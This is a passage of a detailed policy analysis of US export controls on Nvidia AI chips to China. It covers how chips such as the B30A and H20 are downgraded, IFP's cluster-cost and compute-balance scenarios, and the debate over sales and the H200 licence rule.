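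Nvidia can't make nearly enough RTX PRO 5500s to fill China's orders. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that it might fill 5 to 10 per cent of them. A later story, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, puts the orders at $70 billion and the share at 1 per cent, or about $700 million of cards. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the $70 billion is a poor measure of real demand. But some of the demand is certainly real. Weimob, a Chinese marketing software company, plans a cluster of about 5,000 of the cards and intends to rent out what it doesn't use, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

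### Ways to weaken a chip

The B30A has half the dies and memory stacks of the full chip, so it keeps the same balance of arithmetic and memory speed. It suits the same jobs, but a buyer needs two of them to match one full chip. With the graphics cards, Nvidia instead weakened one part of the chip and left the rest alone, which hurts some uses far more than others.

#### Disabling arithmetic circuits

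Nvidia made the H20 by disabling most of the arithmetic capacity on a Hopper die. It made a smaller cut to the RTX 4090D, a gaming card for China that has 456 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, compared with 512 in the ordinary version, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*.

Reducing the number of working circuits slows training and the reading of long prompts much more than the writing of answers. IFP notes that the H20 beats the H100 at running finished models, even though the H100 has almost seven times the H20's TPP.

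The table shows what this means for a buyer, based on the card prices IFP reports. It uses the midpoint of the H20's $10,000 to $13,000 price range, and IFP's TPP figures of 60,000 for the B300 and 30,000 for the B30A.

| Chip | Reported card price | TPP per $100 | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $11,500 | 21 | 348 |
| B30A | $22,500 | 133 | 178 |
| B300 | $53,000 | 113 | 151 |

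The B30A would have offered six times as much processing power per dollar as the H20, and slightly more than a full B300. The H20 offered the most memory bandwidth per dollar of the three. The B30A would therefore have helped Chinese developers most with training, where the H20 restricted them most.

Disabling circuits also wastes factory capacity. TSMC has to make a full-size Hopper die for every H20, but the H20 has only 15 per cent of that die's full arithmetic speed. A B30A would use half the silicon and half the memory of a B300 and deliver half the performance.

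#### Slowing the memory

A chip with slow memory generates answers slowly because it has to read the model from memory for each token. A B300 could read a 70-gigabyte model about 114 times a second, and a B30A about 57 times. The RTX Pro 6000D's memory runs at about 1,400 gigabytes per second, so it could read the model only about 20 times a second, producing about 20 tokens a second for a single user.

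Slow memory does less harm to training. But these cards have less memory than a data-centre chip, so a developer has to split a large model among more of them. This makes the links between the cards more important.

This kind of weakening is more useful to an exporting government now than it was in 2022. Developers now use much of their computing power to run models that write out long chains of reasoning or work as agents for hours. Both tasks consist of generating tokens, which a limit on arithmetic alone barely slows.

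#### Slowing the links between chips

The A800 and H800 had chip-to-chip links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. Slower links hamper jobs that spread one model over many chips, mainly large training runs and serving very large models, but they don't affect a model that fits on one chip.

Good engineers can work around much of this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers overlapped communication with calculation and limited how many machines each token's data was sent to, so the chips were rarely idle. Engineers have no comparable way to make up for missing arithmetic circuits, which is a good reason to prefer limits on the chip itself, as BIS has done since 2023.

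Very slow links between chips can still be a real burden. The workstation cards lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection, so they communicate through standard server slots at about 128 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,800 for a B300's NVLink. Weimob's 5,000 cards could serve many small models but would be poorly suited to training a leading one.

### What a B30A cluster would cost

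IFP tested its claim that the B30A is hardly a downgrade by estimating the cost of a B30A cluster that matches a B300 cluster's peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The B30A cluster needs twice as many chips, and so twice as many eight-chip servers.

Nobody had published a price for a B30A server, so IFP estimated one from older products. An eight-chip H200 server costs about 10 times as much as one H200 card. For the cheaper H20, the multiple is about 13, because the rest of the server costs about the same with either chip. Applying these multiples to the reported card prices gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. Two B30A servers would therefore cost 1.1 times as much as the B300 server they replace.

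IFP assumes that networking costs rise in proportion to the number of chips, so they double. For energy, it notes that an H200 server draws 2.4 times as much power as an H20 server and assumes the same ratio between the B300 and B30A. Two B30A servers would then use 2 / 2.4, or about 0.8, times the energy of one B300 server. The weights come from Epoch AI data on 41 clusters used to train leading models.

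| Cost | Share of B300 cluster's cost | Multiple for B30A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 0.781 |
| Networking | 19% | 2 | 0.380 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.241 |

The B30A cluster costs about 24 per cent more than the B300 cluster, a figure IFP rounds to 20 per cent in its summary. With unrounded inputs, the difference is 25 per cent, so a developer that would have spent $1 billion on B300s would need roughly another $250 million. Most of the extra cost comes from networking.

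#### Changing the price and the networking

The result depends on two guesses, the price of the card and the cost of connecting twice as many cards. The next table varies both and keeps IFP's other assumptions. The highest price in the table, $26,500, is half the reported price of a B300.

| B30A card price | Networking costs the same | Networking costs 1.5 times as much | Networking costs twice as much |
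|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| $22,500 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| $24,000 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| $26,500 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

Doubling the networking cost probably overstates the buyer's expense a little, because it gives every B30A as fast a network connection as a B300, and a chip that does half the work could often manage with a slower, cheaper one. But a cluster with twice as many chips sometimes needs an extra layer of switches. If that raised networking to 2.5 times the B300 figure, the total at $22,500 would be 1.34.

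The 13-fold ratio of server price to card price matters about as much. If the ratio were only 10, as it is for the H200, the total would fall to 1.07.

The energy figure is the least convincing of the three. An H20 draws little power because most of its arithmetic circuits are off, whereas a B30A's single die would run at full speed. Two B30As would more likely use about as much power as one B300. Correcting the figure only raises the total cost from 1.25 to 1.26, because energy is a small part of it.

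IFP also assumes that both clusters would achieve the same share of their peak speed, since the two chips have the same balance of arithmetic and memory. This slightly favours the B30A, because the two dies in a B300 exchange data at 10,000 gigabytes per second, and in a B30A cluster some of that traffic would have to use slower links between chips. If this reduced the cluster's useful speed by 10 per cent, the buyer would need 11 per cent more of everything, and the total would be about 1.39.

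None of these changes would make the B30A's extra cost a serious obstacle for a rich company. Nvidia would have to charge about $44,000 for the B30A, which is physically half a B300, before a B30A cluster cost twice as much as the equivalent B300 cluster. If the US government took a share of the revenue equal to 25 per cent of the server price, and Nvidia passed all of it on, the B30A cluster would cost about 1.44 times as much as the B300 cluster.

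#### The black-market price

A B300 at the US price is the right comparison for estimating how far Chinese labs would lag behind American ones, but Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300. In November 2026, Chinese dealers were openly offering smuggled B300 servers for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). That implies a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000, somewhat above IFP's figure from a year earlier.

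Two B30A servers at IFP's estimated price would cost $585,000, about a sixth of the dealers' top price for the same computing power. The current ban makes Blackwell computing several times more expensive for Chinese buyers who can get it, and approving the B30A would remove nearly all of that extra cost. Given the black-market price, Nvidia could probably have charged much more than $22,500, but we can't infer what ByteDance would pay for a hundred thousand chips from what a few desperate buyers will pay for scarce, illegal goods.

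### Nvidia's case for selling one

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued for years that the United States should compete for the Chinese market. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In his written testimony for the December hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Both principles fit a downgraded Blackwell well.

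The commercial argument for sales is that Nvidia could spend the revenue from China on developing its next chips. IFP puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls at 26 per cent. Developers who use Nvidia chips also write programs for Nvidia's software tools, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and effort. As long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers to find faults in its chips and fewer outside programmers to improve its software. Wccftech cites brokerage research that smaller Chinese AI developers preferred Nvidia for its better software and better performance in clusters.

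A downgraded chip would have to be good enough to win over Chinese developers. The RTX Pro 6000D attracted little interest from the largest Chinese companies even before Beijing blocked it. An advocate of sales can reasonably argue that Washington kept allowing only chips too weak to hold the market, and that the B30A was the first that Chinese companies would have chosen over Huawei's on merit. But the same qualities would have made the B30A useful for training leading models, and nobody has proposed a chip that would attract Chinese developers without also helping them train such models.

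IFP replies that Huawei wouldn't lose many sales. It argues that Huawei can sell every chip it makes and is limited by production, so Nvidia's chips would add to China's supply without replacing much of it. IFP also expects Beijing to reserve some customers for Chinese suppliers whatever Washington allows, as it did in 2023 when it barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure.

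The orders for the RTX Pro 5500 support IFP on the first point. Chinese companies would be unlikely to try to buy millions of workstation cards for AI work if they could get enough good Chinese chips. The orders also support Nvidia's claim that demand exists and that Beijing will sometimes let companies buy.

IFP's reply is weaker over a longer period because Huawei's output isn't fixed. Guaranteed customers and high prices give a company more money and more reason to expand. Nvidia has a good case that B30A sales would have slowed this expansion if Huawei is mainly short of money and customers. But if Huawei is mainly short of manufacturing equipment and HBM, which export controls restrict separately, losing some customers to Nvidia would have little effect on how many chips it can make.

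## What Blackwell sales would do to the balance of computing power

A Chinese company building a cluster from B30As would have paid only a little more than an American company using B300s. How much sales would have narrowed the gap between the two countries therefore depends mainly on how many chips China bought. IFP modeled nine scenarios for 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, American users get 31 times as much new computing power that year as Chinese users. If Nvidia sells China a moderate number of B30As, American users get about four times as much. In the most extreme scenario, China gets slightly more than the United States.

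### The nine scenarios

IFP adds up different chips in B300-equivalents, counting each chip in proportion to its TPP. A B30A is half a B300-equivalent, and an H100 or H200 is about a quarter.

IFP expected American companies' new chips in 2026 to total 6.89 million B300-equivalents, and Chinese companies' to total 167,000. For the American figure, it assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during the year, which takes 4.34 million B300-equivalents of new chips, and that Nvidia would account for 63 per cent of American output. For the Chinese figure, it averaged two forecasts for Huawei and added 50 per cent for other Chinese designers.

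Call American output P, Chinese output D, and the American chips that reach China S, whether Nvidia sells them or smugglers bring them in. IFP assumes that the United States gets 75 per cent of the American chips that don't go to China, and that partner countries get the rest. If manufacturers can make the chips for China on top of what they had already planned, then:

US lead = 0.75 × P / (S + D)

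If they can't, every chip for China comes out of another customer's order:

US lead = 0.75 × (P − S) / (S + D)

These two formulas reproduce all nine of IFP's results.

| Scenario | Chips reaching China (million B300-equivalents) | US lead if supply can expand | US lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, but China smuggles in 4% of American chips | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
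| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American designers sell China 45% | 3.10 | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads 1.1-fold) |

In the first row, the United States gets 0.75 × 6.89 = 5.17 million B300-equivalents and China has only its own 0.167 million, so the ratio is 31.

In the third row, China buys 26 per cent of Nvidia's 4.34 million, or 1.13 million, and its own chips bring its total to 1.30 million. If supply can expand, the United States still gets 5.17 million, 4.0 times China's total.

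In the last row, China buys 45 per cent of 6.89 million, or 3.10 million. With fixed supply, that leaves 3.79 million for everyone else. The American share is 2.84 million, against 3.27 million for China. (For the version with expandable supply, IFP gives the share China buys as 31 per cent, but this must be a slip. Only 45 per cent produces a lead of 1.6, and 31 per cent is what China's purchases come to as a share of the enlarged total.)

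The 31-fold figure is sensitive to errors because it divides by a very small number, IFP's forecast of Chinese chip production. If Chinese companies made twice as many chips as IFP expected, the lead without exports would halve to 15.5, but the lead with moderate B30A sales would only fall from 4.0 to 3.5. Errors in the forecast therefore affect the estimated benefit of a ban much more than the estimated lead after large sales.

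A ratio also doesn't show how much China could do with the chips. The largest models now use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. China's expected output for 2026 would equal one cluster of 100,000 B300s and most of another. Sales of 1.13 million B300-equivalents would add eleven more. These totals matter more than the ratio if the main concern is that China will train a leading model at all, since a country can be far behind overall and still have enough chips for one very large project.

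The ratio of US to Chinese computing power matters more for developers' other uses of chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running the models it released. Carnegie argues that a lead compounds because more chips allow better products, which bring in revenue for more chips and research.

### How many chips China would buy

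IFP's 26 per cent is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Nvidia then earned more from gaming cards than from data centres, so the figure is a weak guide to China's likely share of AI chip sales. The 45 per cent is based on makers of chipmaking equipment. Several American and allied equipment makers earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China in 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling machines with government subsidies. Chinese AI companies would have a similar reason to stockpile B30As, since Washington might withdraw permission at any time.

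Sales of 1.13 million B300-equivalents would amount to about 2.3 million B30As, which would cost $51 billion at the reported $22,500 each, before servers and networking. The 45 per cent scenario would require 3.9 million B30As, at a cost of $88 billion. By October 2026, three Chinese companies had ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia's much weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, so $51 billion seems affordable for Chinese buyers even if those orders were inflated. They would struggle to afford $88 billion without subsidies.

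The Carnegie Endowment cites another IFP estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions. If these are H200s, they amount to only 530,000 B300-equivalents, and the American lead would be about 7.4 to 1.

The bigger uncertainty is how many chips Beijing would let in. It discouraged purchases of the H200 even after BIS began granting licences. Tang and Tran cite reports that in some cases it allowed imports only if buyers also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 Chinese to 30 imported. Suppose Beijing applied this ratio strictly to spending on B30As. Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Adding half as much for other Chinese designers, as IFP does, gives $18 billion. That would permit $7.7 billion of imports, or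 about 340,000 B30As, and the American lead would be about 15-fold.

A Chinese quota on chip imports could have much of the effect of an American quota on exports. But American policymakers could hardly rely on it, because Beijing can relax the quota whenever it wants more chips. IFP predicted in 2025 that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia imports would soon end or shrink, since Chinese firms couldn't make enough chips themselves. That prediction was only half right, because more than a year later Beijing was still discouraging some imports while letting companies order others.

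### Whether the chips would come from other customers

Supply is elastic if producers respond to extra demand by making more, and inelastic if they can't. IFP models only the two extremes.

If supply is fixed and China buys 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, American users lose about 0.85 million B300-equivalents, or 16 per cent of what they would have had. That would be a serious loss for companies already waiting for chips. China's gain alone lowers the US-to-China ratio from 31 to 4.0, and the American loss lowers it further to 3.3.

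Chip supply looked fairly inelastic in 2026. In May, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, described the chip supply chain as increasingly strained (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). It also reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because memory is scarce and expensive.

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, makes the best case that sales to China need not leave American customers with fewer chips. In *Export Controls*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, he argues that Nvidia can't switch production between the H200 and its newer Rubin chips because the H200 uses an older TSMC process, different packaging and an older type of memory. His argument is convincing for the dies but less so for memory, because the same few companies make both types and must divide their factories between them.

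Very little of the argument applies to the B30A, which would use the same dies, memory and packaging as the B300. In a year when Nvidia could sell every B300 it made, every two B30As sold to China would have meant roughly one fewer B300 for other buyers.

Over several years, however, supply can grow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If Nvidia could promise its suppliers Chinese orders years ahead, they could build factories to meet that demand. But BIS rules have rarely lasted long enough for that, so any sales Washington approved at short notice would probably come largely out of other customers' supply.

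IFP also applies the fixed-supply formula to a different case, in which Chinese companies switch from renting chips from American cloud providers to buying their own. American providers would then need fewer chips, but Chinese companies were already using the computing power those providers would give up. Counting the sale as a full Chinese gain therefore exaggerates the shift, because the sale would change who owned the chips more than who benefited from them.

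### What the count leaves out

#### Partners' chips

The 75 per cent American share can be checked against Epoch AI's figures. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States therefore received about 80 per cent of what didn't go to China. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, wherever their data centres were.

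Using 80 per cent would raise every lead in the table by a fifteenth, so 31 would become 33 and 4.0 would become 4.3. Because the split changes every lead by the same proportion, it doesn't affect which policy leaves the larger lead.

#### Chips already in use

IFP counts only the chips made in 2026, though developers use chips for years. A rough count that includes older chips gives less extreme results. IFP estimates that the world had 3.34 million B300-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Adding other American designers' chips in the same proportion as before gives 5.3 million, of which the American share would be about 4.0 million.

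Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power, which would put the total at about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 520,000 B300-equivalents. That total doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

By this estimate, the United States had about 7.6 times as much computing power as China at the end of 2025, close to the ratio of 7.2 implied by their shares of 72 and 10 per cent. The next table adds the chips from 2026.

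| Scenario | US lead in new chips | US lead in all chips, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 31 | 13 |
| 26% of Nvidia's output, supply expands | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 45% of Nvidia's output, supply expands | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 45% of all American output, supply fixed | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Even in the most extreme scenario, the United States is still well ahead after one year. But production is growing so fast that new chips soon provide more computing power than old ones. If sales continued at the same rate, the US lead in all chips would move towards its lead in new ones. IFP's figures are therefore a better guide to where the balance is heading than to where it would stand at the end of 2026.

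#### Peak speed and useful work

B300-equivalents compare chips by their highest TPP, which a B300 reaches with 4-bit arithmetic, while Chinese chips have no higher TPP at 4 bits than at 8. At 8 bits, which is more typical of training, a B300's TPP is 36,000 instead of 60,000, so each Chinese chip counts for 1.67 times as much relative to a B300. If all American output were Blackwell chips, using the 8-bit figure would reduce the American lead from 31-fold to about 19-fold without exports, and from 4.0-fold to 3.7-fold with moderate B30A sales.

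Poor software has the opposite effect, because developers get less of the advertised speed out of Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

Nobody has good data on how heavily Chinese companies use their chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the country's computing power from demand for AI, assumes that 10 to 30 per cent of the installed chips are working at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the estimate by roughly 186,000 H100s.

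Chinese developers already write software for Nvidia's chips, so they could start using B30As quickly. IFP's method therefore probably understates what China would gain from buying B30As rather than Huawei chips with the same total TPP.

### How the forecasts turned out

Nvidia never sold a B30A, so 2026 can't test IFP's estimates of Chinese demand. It does offer a check on production and smuggling.

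Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, a little under 4 per cent as much. Epoch's unit differs from IFP's because Epoch compares chips mainly by their 8-bit speed. Dividing by 3.79, the ratio of a B300's TPP to an H100's, gives 6.1 million B300-equivalents for Nvidia and 232,000 for Huawei. The Nvidia figure is a minimum, because the 8-bit comparison leaves out the extra speed of Blackwell and Rubin chips at 4 bits.

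| Output in 2026 (B300-equivalents) | Forecasts used by IFP in October 2025 | Based on Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.34 million | at least 6.1 million |
| Huawei | 62,000 to 160,000 | 232,000 |

Nvidia's output was at least 40 per cent above the forecast, and Huawei's was 45 per cent above the top of its forecast range, though much of Huawei's output used stockpiled foreign parts or slower memory. The Nvidia figure depends on large Rubin shipments late in the year. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July, according to Epoch AI, but reported $20 billion of them in the following quarter.

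With these figures and IFP's allowances for other designers, American output is at least 9.6 million B300-equivalents and Chinese output is about 350,000. The estimated American lead with no exports or smuggling falls from 31-fold to 21-fold. If Nvidia had sold China 26 per cent of its output, the lead would have been 3.8-fold, almost exactly what IFP calculated a year earlier using much lower production figures.

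Some advocates of denial still use the old estimates. A 2026 Hudson Institute paper, for example, repeats IFP's forecast that Huawei would make 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power as the United States. The newer estimates are up to about 2.4 per cent, which hardly affects the advocates' argument.

Smuggling affects it much more. IFP based its 4 per cent figure on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If those were H100s, they made up 4 per cent of that year's American output.

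Later evidence suggests that the trade has stayed large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.2 million H200s, or 310,000 B300-equivalents. The B300-equivalent total would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells. These chips probably accumulated over several years, whereas IFP assumed 276,000 for 2026 alone, but the two figures are at least similar in size.

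The US lead in computing power was therefore never really 31-fold or 21-fold. With 4 per cent smuggling and the newer production figures, the lead under a ban is about 10-fold. B30A sales would reduce it to about 4-fold or less.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

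### Why Nvidia and some officials want to sell

Advocates of sales mostly accept that China would get more computing power, but argue that the United States would gain something more lasting in return. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, sets out the argument at length in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, written for the Asia Society. He reports that David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, questioned whether the United States should try to keep an absolute lead. Sacks and Jensen Huang both argued for selling less advanced chips so that Chinese developers would stay "addicted" to American technology.

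#### Money for research

Chinese sales would help pay for Nvidia's research. The $51 billion from 2.3 million B30As would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its late 2026 rate of $115.8 billion a quarter. Triolo also cites a 2024 New York Fed study which found that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies whose technology they are supposed to protect.

However, sales to China bring in extra money only if supply can expand. When Nvidia can't make enough chips for its existing customers, a sale to China replaces a sale to someone else, and Nvidia gains only if the Chinese buyer pays more. The two most attractive claims for sales, that they would fund American research and that they wouldn't deprive American buyers, therefore both assume that supply can expand. That was a poor assumption for 2026, but it would be a better one for a policy that Nvidia's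 suppliers could plan around.

#### Developers on Nvidia's software

The argument about software is stronger. Demanding customers helped Nvidia build much of its lead by finding faults in its software. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, partly because export controls push more of their work onto its Ascend chips. Those labs also tend to publish their methods, so Huawei could learn from them more easily than Nvidia learns from secretive Western companies.

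Huawei is trying to make it easier for AI labs to switch from Nvidia's chips to its own Ascend chips. It has published much of the code for CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, and its Ascend 950 chip supports the style of programming that CUDA uses. Once a lab has rewritten its programs and trained its engineers on Ascend, it has less reason to return to Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China, so their habits could affect which chips people in other countries use.

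Chinese dependence on Nvidia could also give Washington leverage, but only as long as Chinese companies have no good alternative. Tang and Tran think China may instead use H200 imports to meet its immediate needs while its own industry grows. China would then benefit from American chips without developing the lasting dependence that is supposed to justify selling them.

#### Competition for Huawei

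Huang also argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, replies that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both have a commercial interest, because Nvidia would make the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

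PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reports that a scandal involving Huang had by then stirred debate over whether Washington was doing enough to keep advanced chips out of China. This made sales less likely, but it doesn't affect whether he is right about Huawei.

### Whether Huawei would sell fewer chips

To support its claim that Huawei is short of factories rather than customers, IFP estimates that in 2025 the United States and its partners could make 35 to 38 times as many advanced processor dies as China, after adjusting for quality. It also estimates that around 12.5 per cent of Huawei's AI chips work, compared with a conservative 60 per cent of Nvidia's. After accounting for this difference as well, IFP puts the advantage at 170 to 180 times.

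Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar argument about the H200 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He writes that selling China 3 million H200s would provide more computing power than Chinese industry could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Until then, Nvidia's chips would mostly add to Huawei's.

Beijing can also guarantee Huawei's sales without giving up much computing power from Nvidia. If China had bought 1.13 million B300-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026, Chinese production, as forecast by IFP, would have made up only 13 per cent of the combined total. The government could have told companies to buy every Chinese chip available and still let them get seven-eighths of their computing power from Nvidia.

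The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce (2026) expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Beijing encouraged companies to use them, and it would probably have been at least as concerned about Huawei's prospects if the B30A had been available.

Advocates of sales can reasonably reply that competition could lower Huawei's prices and profits even if it sold every chip. Buyers forced to buy a quota of Huawei chips might also use them for routine work and keep their best engineers on Nvidia chips, so Huawei would learn less from its customers.

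The weight of this answer depends on the date. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects it to make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, still about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes no more than 12 to 18 million in 2030, well below what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Losing some profit would probably have little effect on Huawei's output for the next two years or so. Competition from Nvidia could matter much more around 2030, when Huawei may have enough memory and factories to serve most Chinese customers, but by then China would have had access to B30As for several years.

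### Whether denial sped up Chinese chipmaking

Huawei has grown under the controls. Epoch AI estimates that it made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Its AI chip revenue is expected to reach $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion the year before. TrendForce says China's AI sector has responded to restrictions by speeding up work on its own supply chain, and CSIS and Triolo both argue that American controls caused this acceleration.

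The tighter rules of November 2026 seem to be pushing in the same direction. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that China is pushing harder for self-reliance. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) predict a faster shift to domestic chips, but Global Times is a state newspaper, and Beijing would like Washington to believe that controls backfire.

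These are signs of higher demand for Chinese chips, but they don't establish that China makes more of them than it would have if Nvidia had been free to sell. Chinese suppliers' 90 per cent share, for example, partly reflects the loss of Nvidia's chips, which raises that share even if Chinese factories produce nothing extra. The number of Huawei's Ascend chips nearly doubled in 2026, but the amount of computing power added worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Huawei was probably losing ground worldwide while Chinese suppliers took over the market at home.

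Chinese companies are also still short of chips. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. They wouldn't have to if restricting US chip sales had already led Chinese chipmakers to produce enough.

China's earlier behaviour is another reason to doubt that selling it Nvidia chips would slow its own chip industry. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. Huawei also built up its supplies while Nvidia was legally selling the H20 in China. Through 2024 it reportedly got TSMC to make 2.9 million Ascend dies in breach of American rules, enough, according to IFP, to match the computing power of 290,000 B300s. An advocate of sales could answer that the H20 was too weak to keep customers loyal. That is fair, but it leaves no recent example of China's chip industry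 slowing down while Nvidia freely sold its best chips there.

The clearest case of controls backfiring involves factory equipment. Triolo points out that when Chinese chip factories can't buy foreign machines, they have to work with Chinese toolmakers, whose products improve through use in real production. Those toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China. This mechanism is plausible, and it could still do harm even though it started from a low base. But selling Blackwell chips to China wouldn't reverse it, because the factories still couldn't buy the foreign machines.

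So denying chips to China has probably brought Huawei more money and more attention from good developers, but not yet many more chips. This is a drawback of the policy, and it will grow if Chinese factories overcome their shortages. There is much less evidence that B30A sales would have persuaded Beijing to give up on domestic chips. Tang and Tran see no sign that the H200 decision changed Beijing's plans.

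### Choosing a lead

Washington could also decide how large a lead it wants and limit sales accordingly. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* takes a middle position, proposing that the US sell only chips that match what China can make and protect the American lead in total computing power. The H200 would already be too strong under that standard, with about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth.

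IFP's formula can be turned round to find the limit. For a lead of R, with expandable supply, the number of chips that can reach China is:

S = 0.75 × P / R − D

Under IFP's original forecasts, a tenfold US lead would leave room for 0.35 million B300-equivalents of sold and smuggled chips, or about 700,000 B30As. IFP assumes that smuggling accounts for 0.28 million B300-equivalents, so Nvidia could sell only about 150,000 B30As before the lead fell below tenfold. For a fivefold lead, it could sell about 1.2 million. Better enforcement would allow more legal sales at the same lead, while a sales limit that ignored smuggling would let far more computing power into China than Washington intended.

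## Conditional licences: the H200 rule as a model

The January 2026 rule on the H200 already caps China's purchases of AI chips at a level tied to American purchases. Nvidia's supporters could ask BIS to extend the rule to Blackwell, an extension critics feared from the start. By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 900,000 chips, but Beijing has let only a small share of them into mainland China.

### What an exporter has to show

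An application gets case-by-case review only if the chip is below both performance limits, ships from the United States and goes to a user in China or Macau. Exports to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries still face a presumption of denial. According to McGuire in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, this stops Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but it also ensures that the chips are used inside China, which frees Chinese-made chips for use elsewhere.

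The exporter must supply a set of certifications with its application or promise to supply them before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies again.

#### American supply

The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. This certification covers orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia has to consider orders for Blackwell and Rubin as well as the H200. The exporter also certifies that making the chips for China won't take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.

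Nvidia could hardly have met a strict reading of these conditions in 2026. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) notes that the H200 uses the same TSMC process and advanced packaging as Blackwell. TSMC's chief executive had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which has roughly 60 per cent of the HBM market, had sold all its HBM for the year, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand.

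McGuire concludes that BIS would probably block most or all exports if it applied the rule faithfully. BIS has since approved exports of hundreds of thousands of chips, so it evidently reads the supply conditions less strictly than McGuire does. The conditions would be even harder to meet for a B30A, which would use the same dies and memory as the B300. CNAS notes that they also don't protect buyers in allied countries.

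#### The 50 per cent cap

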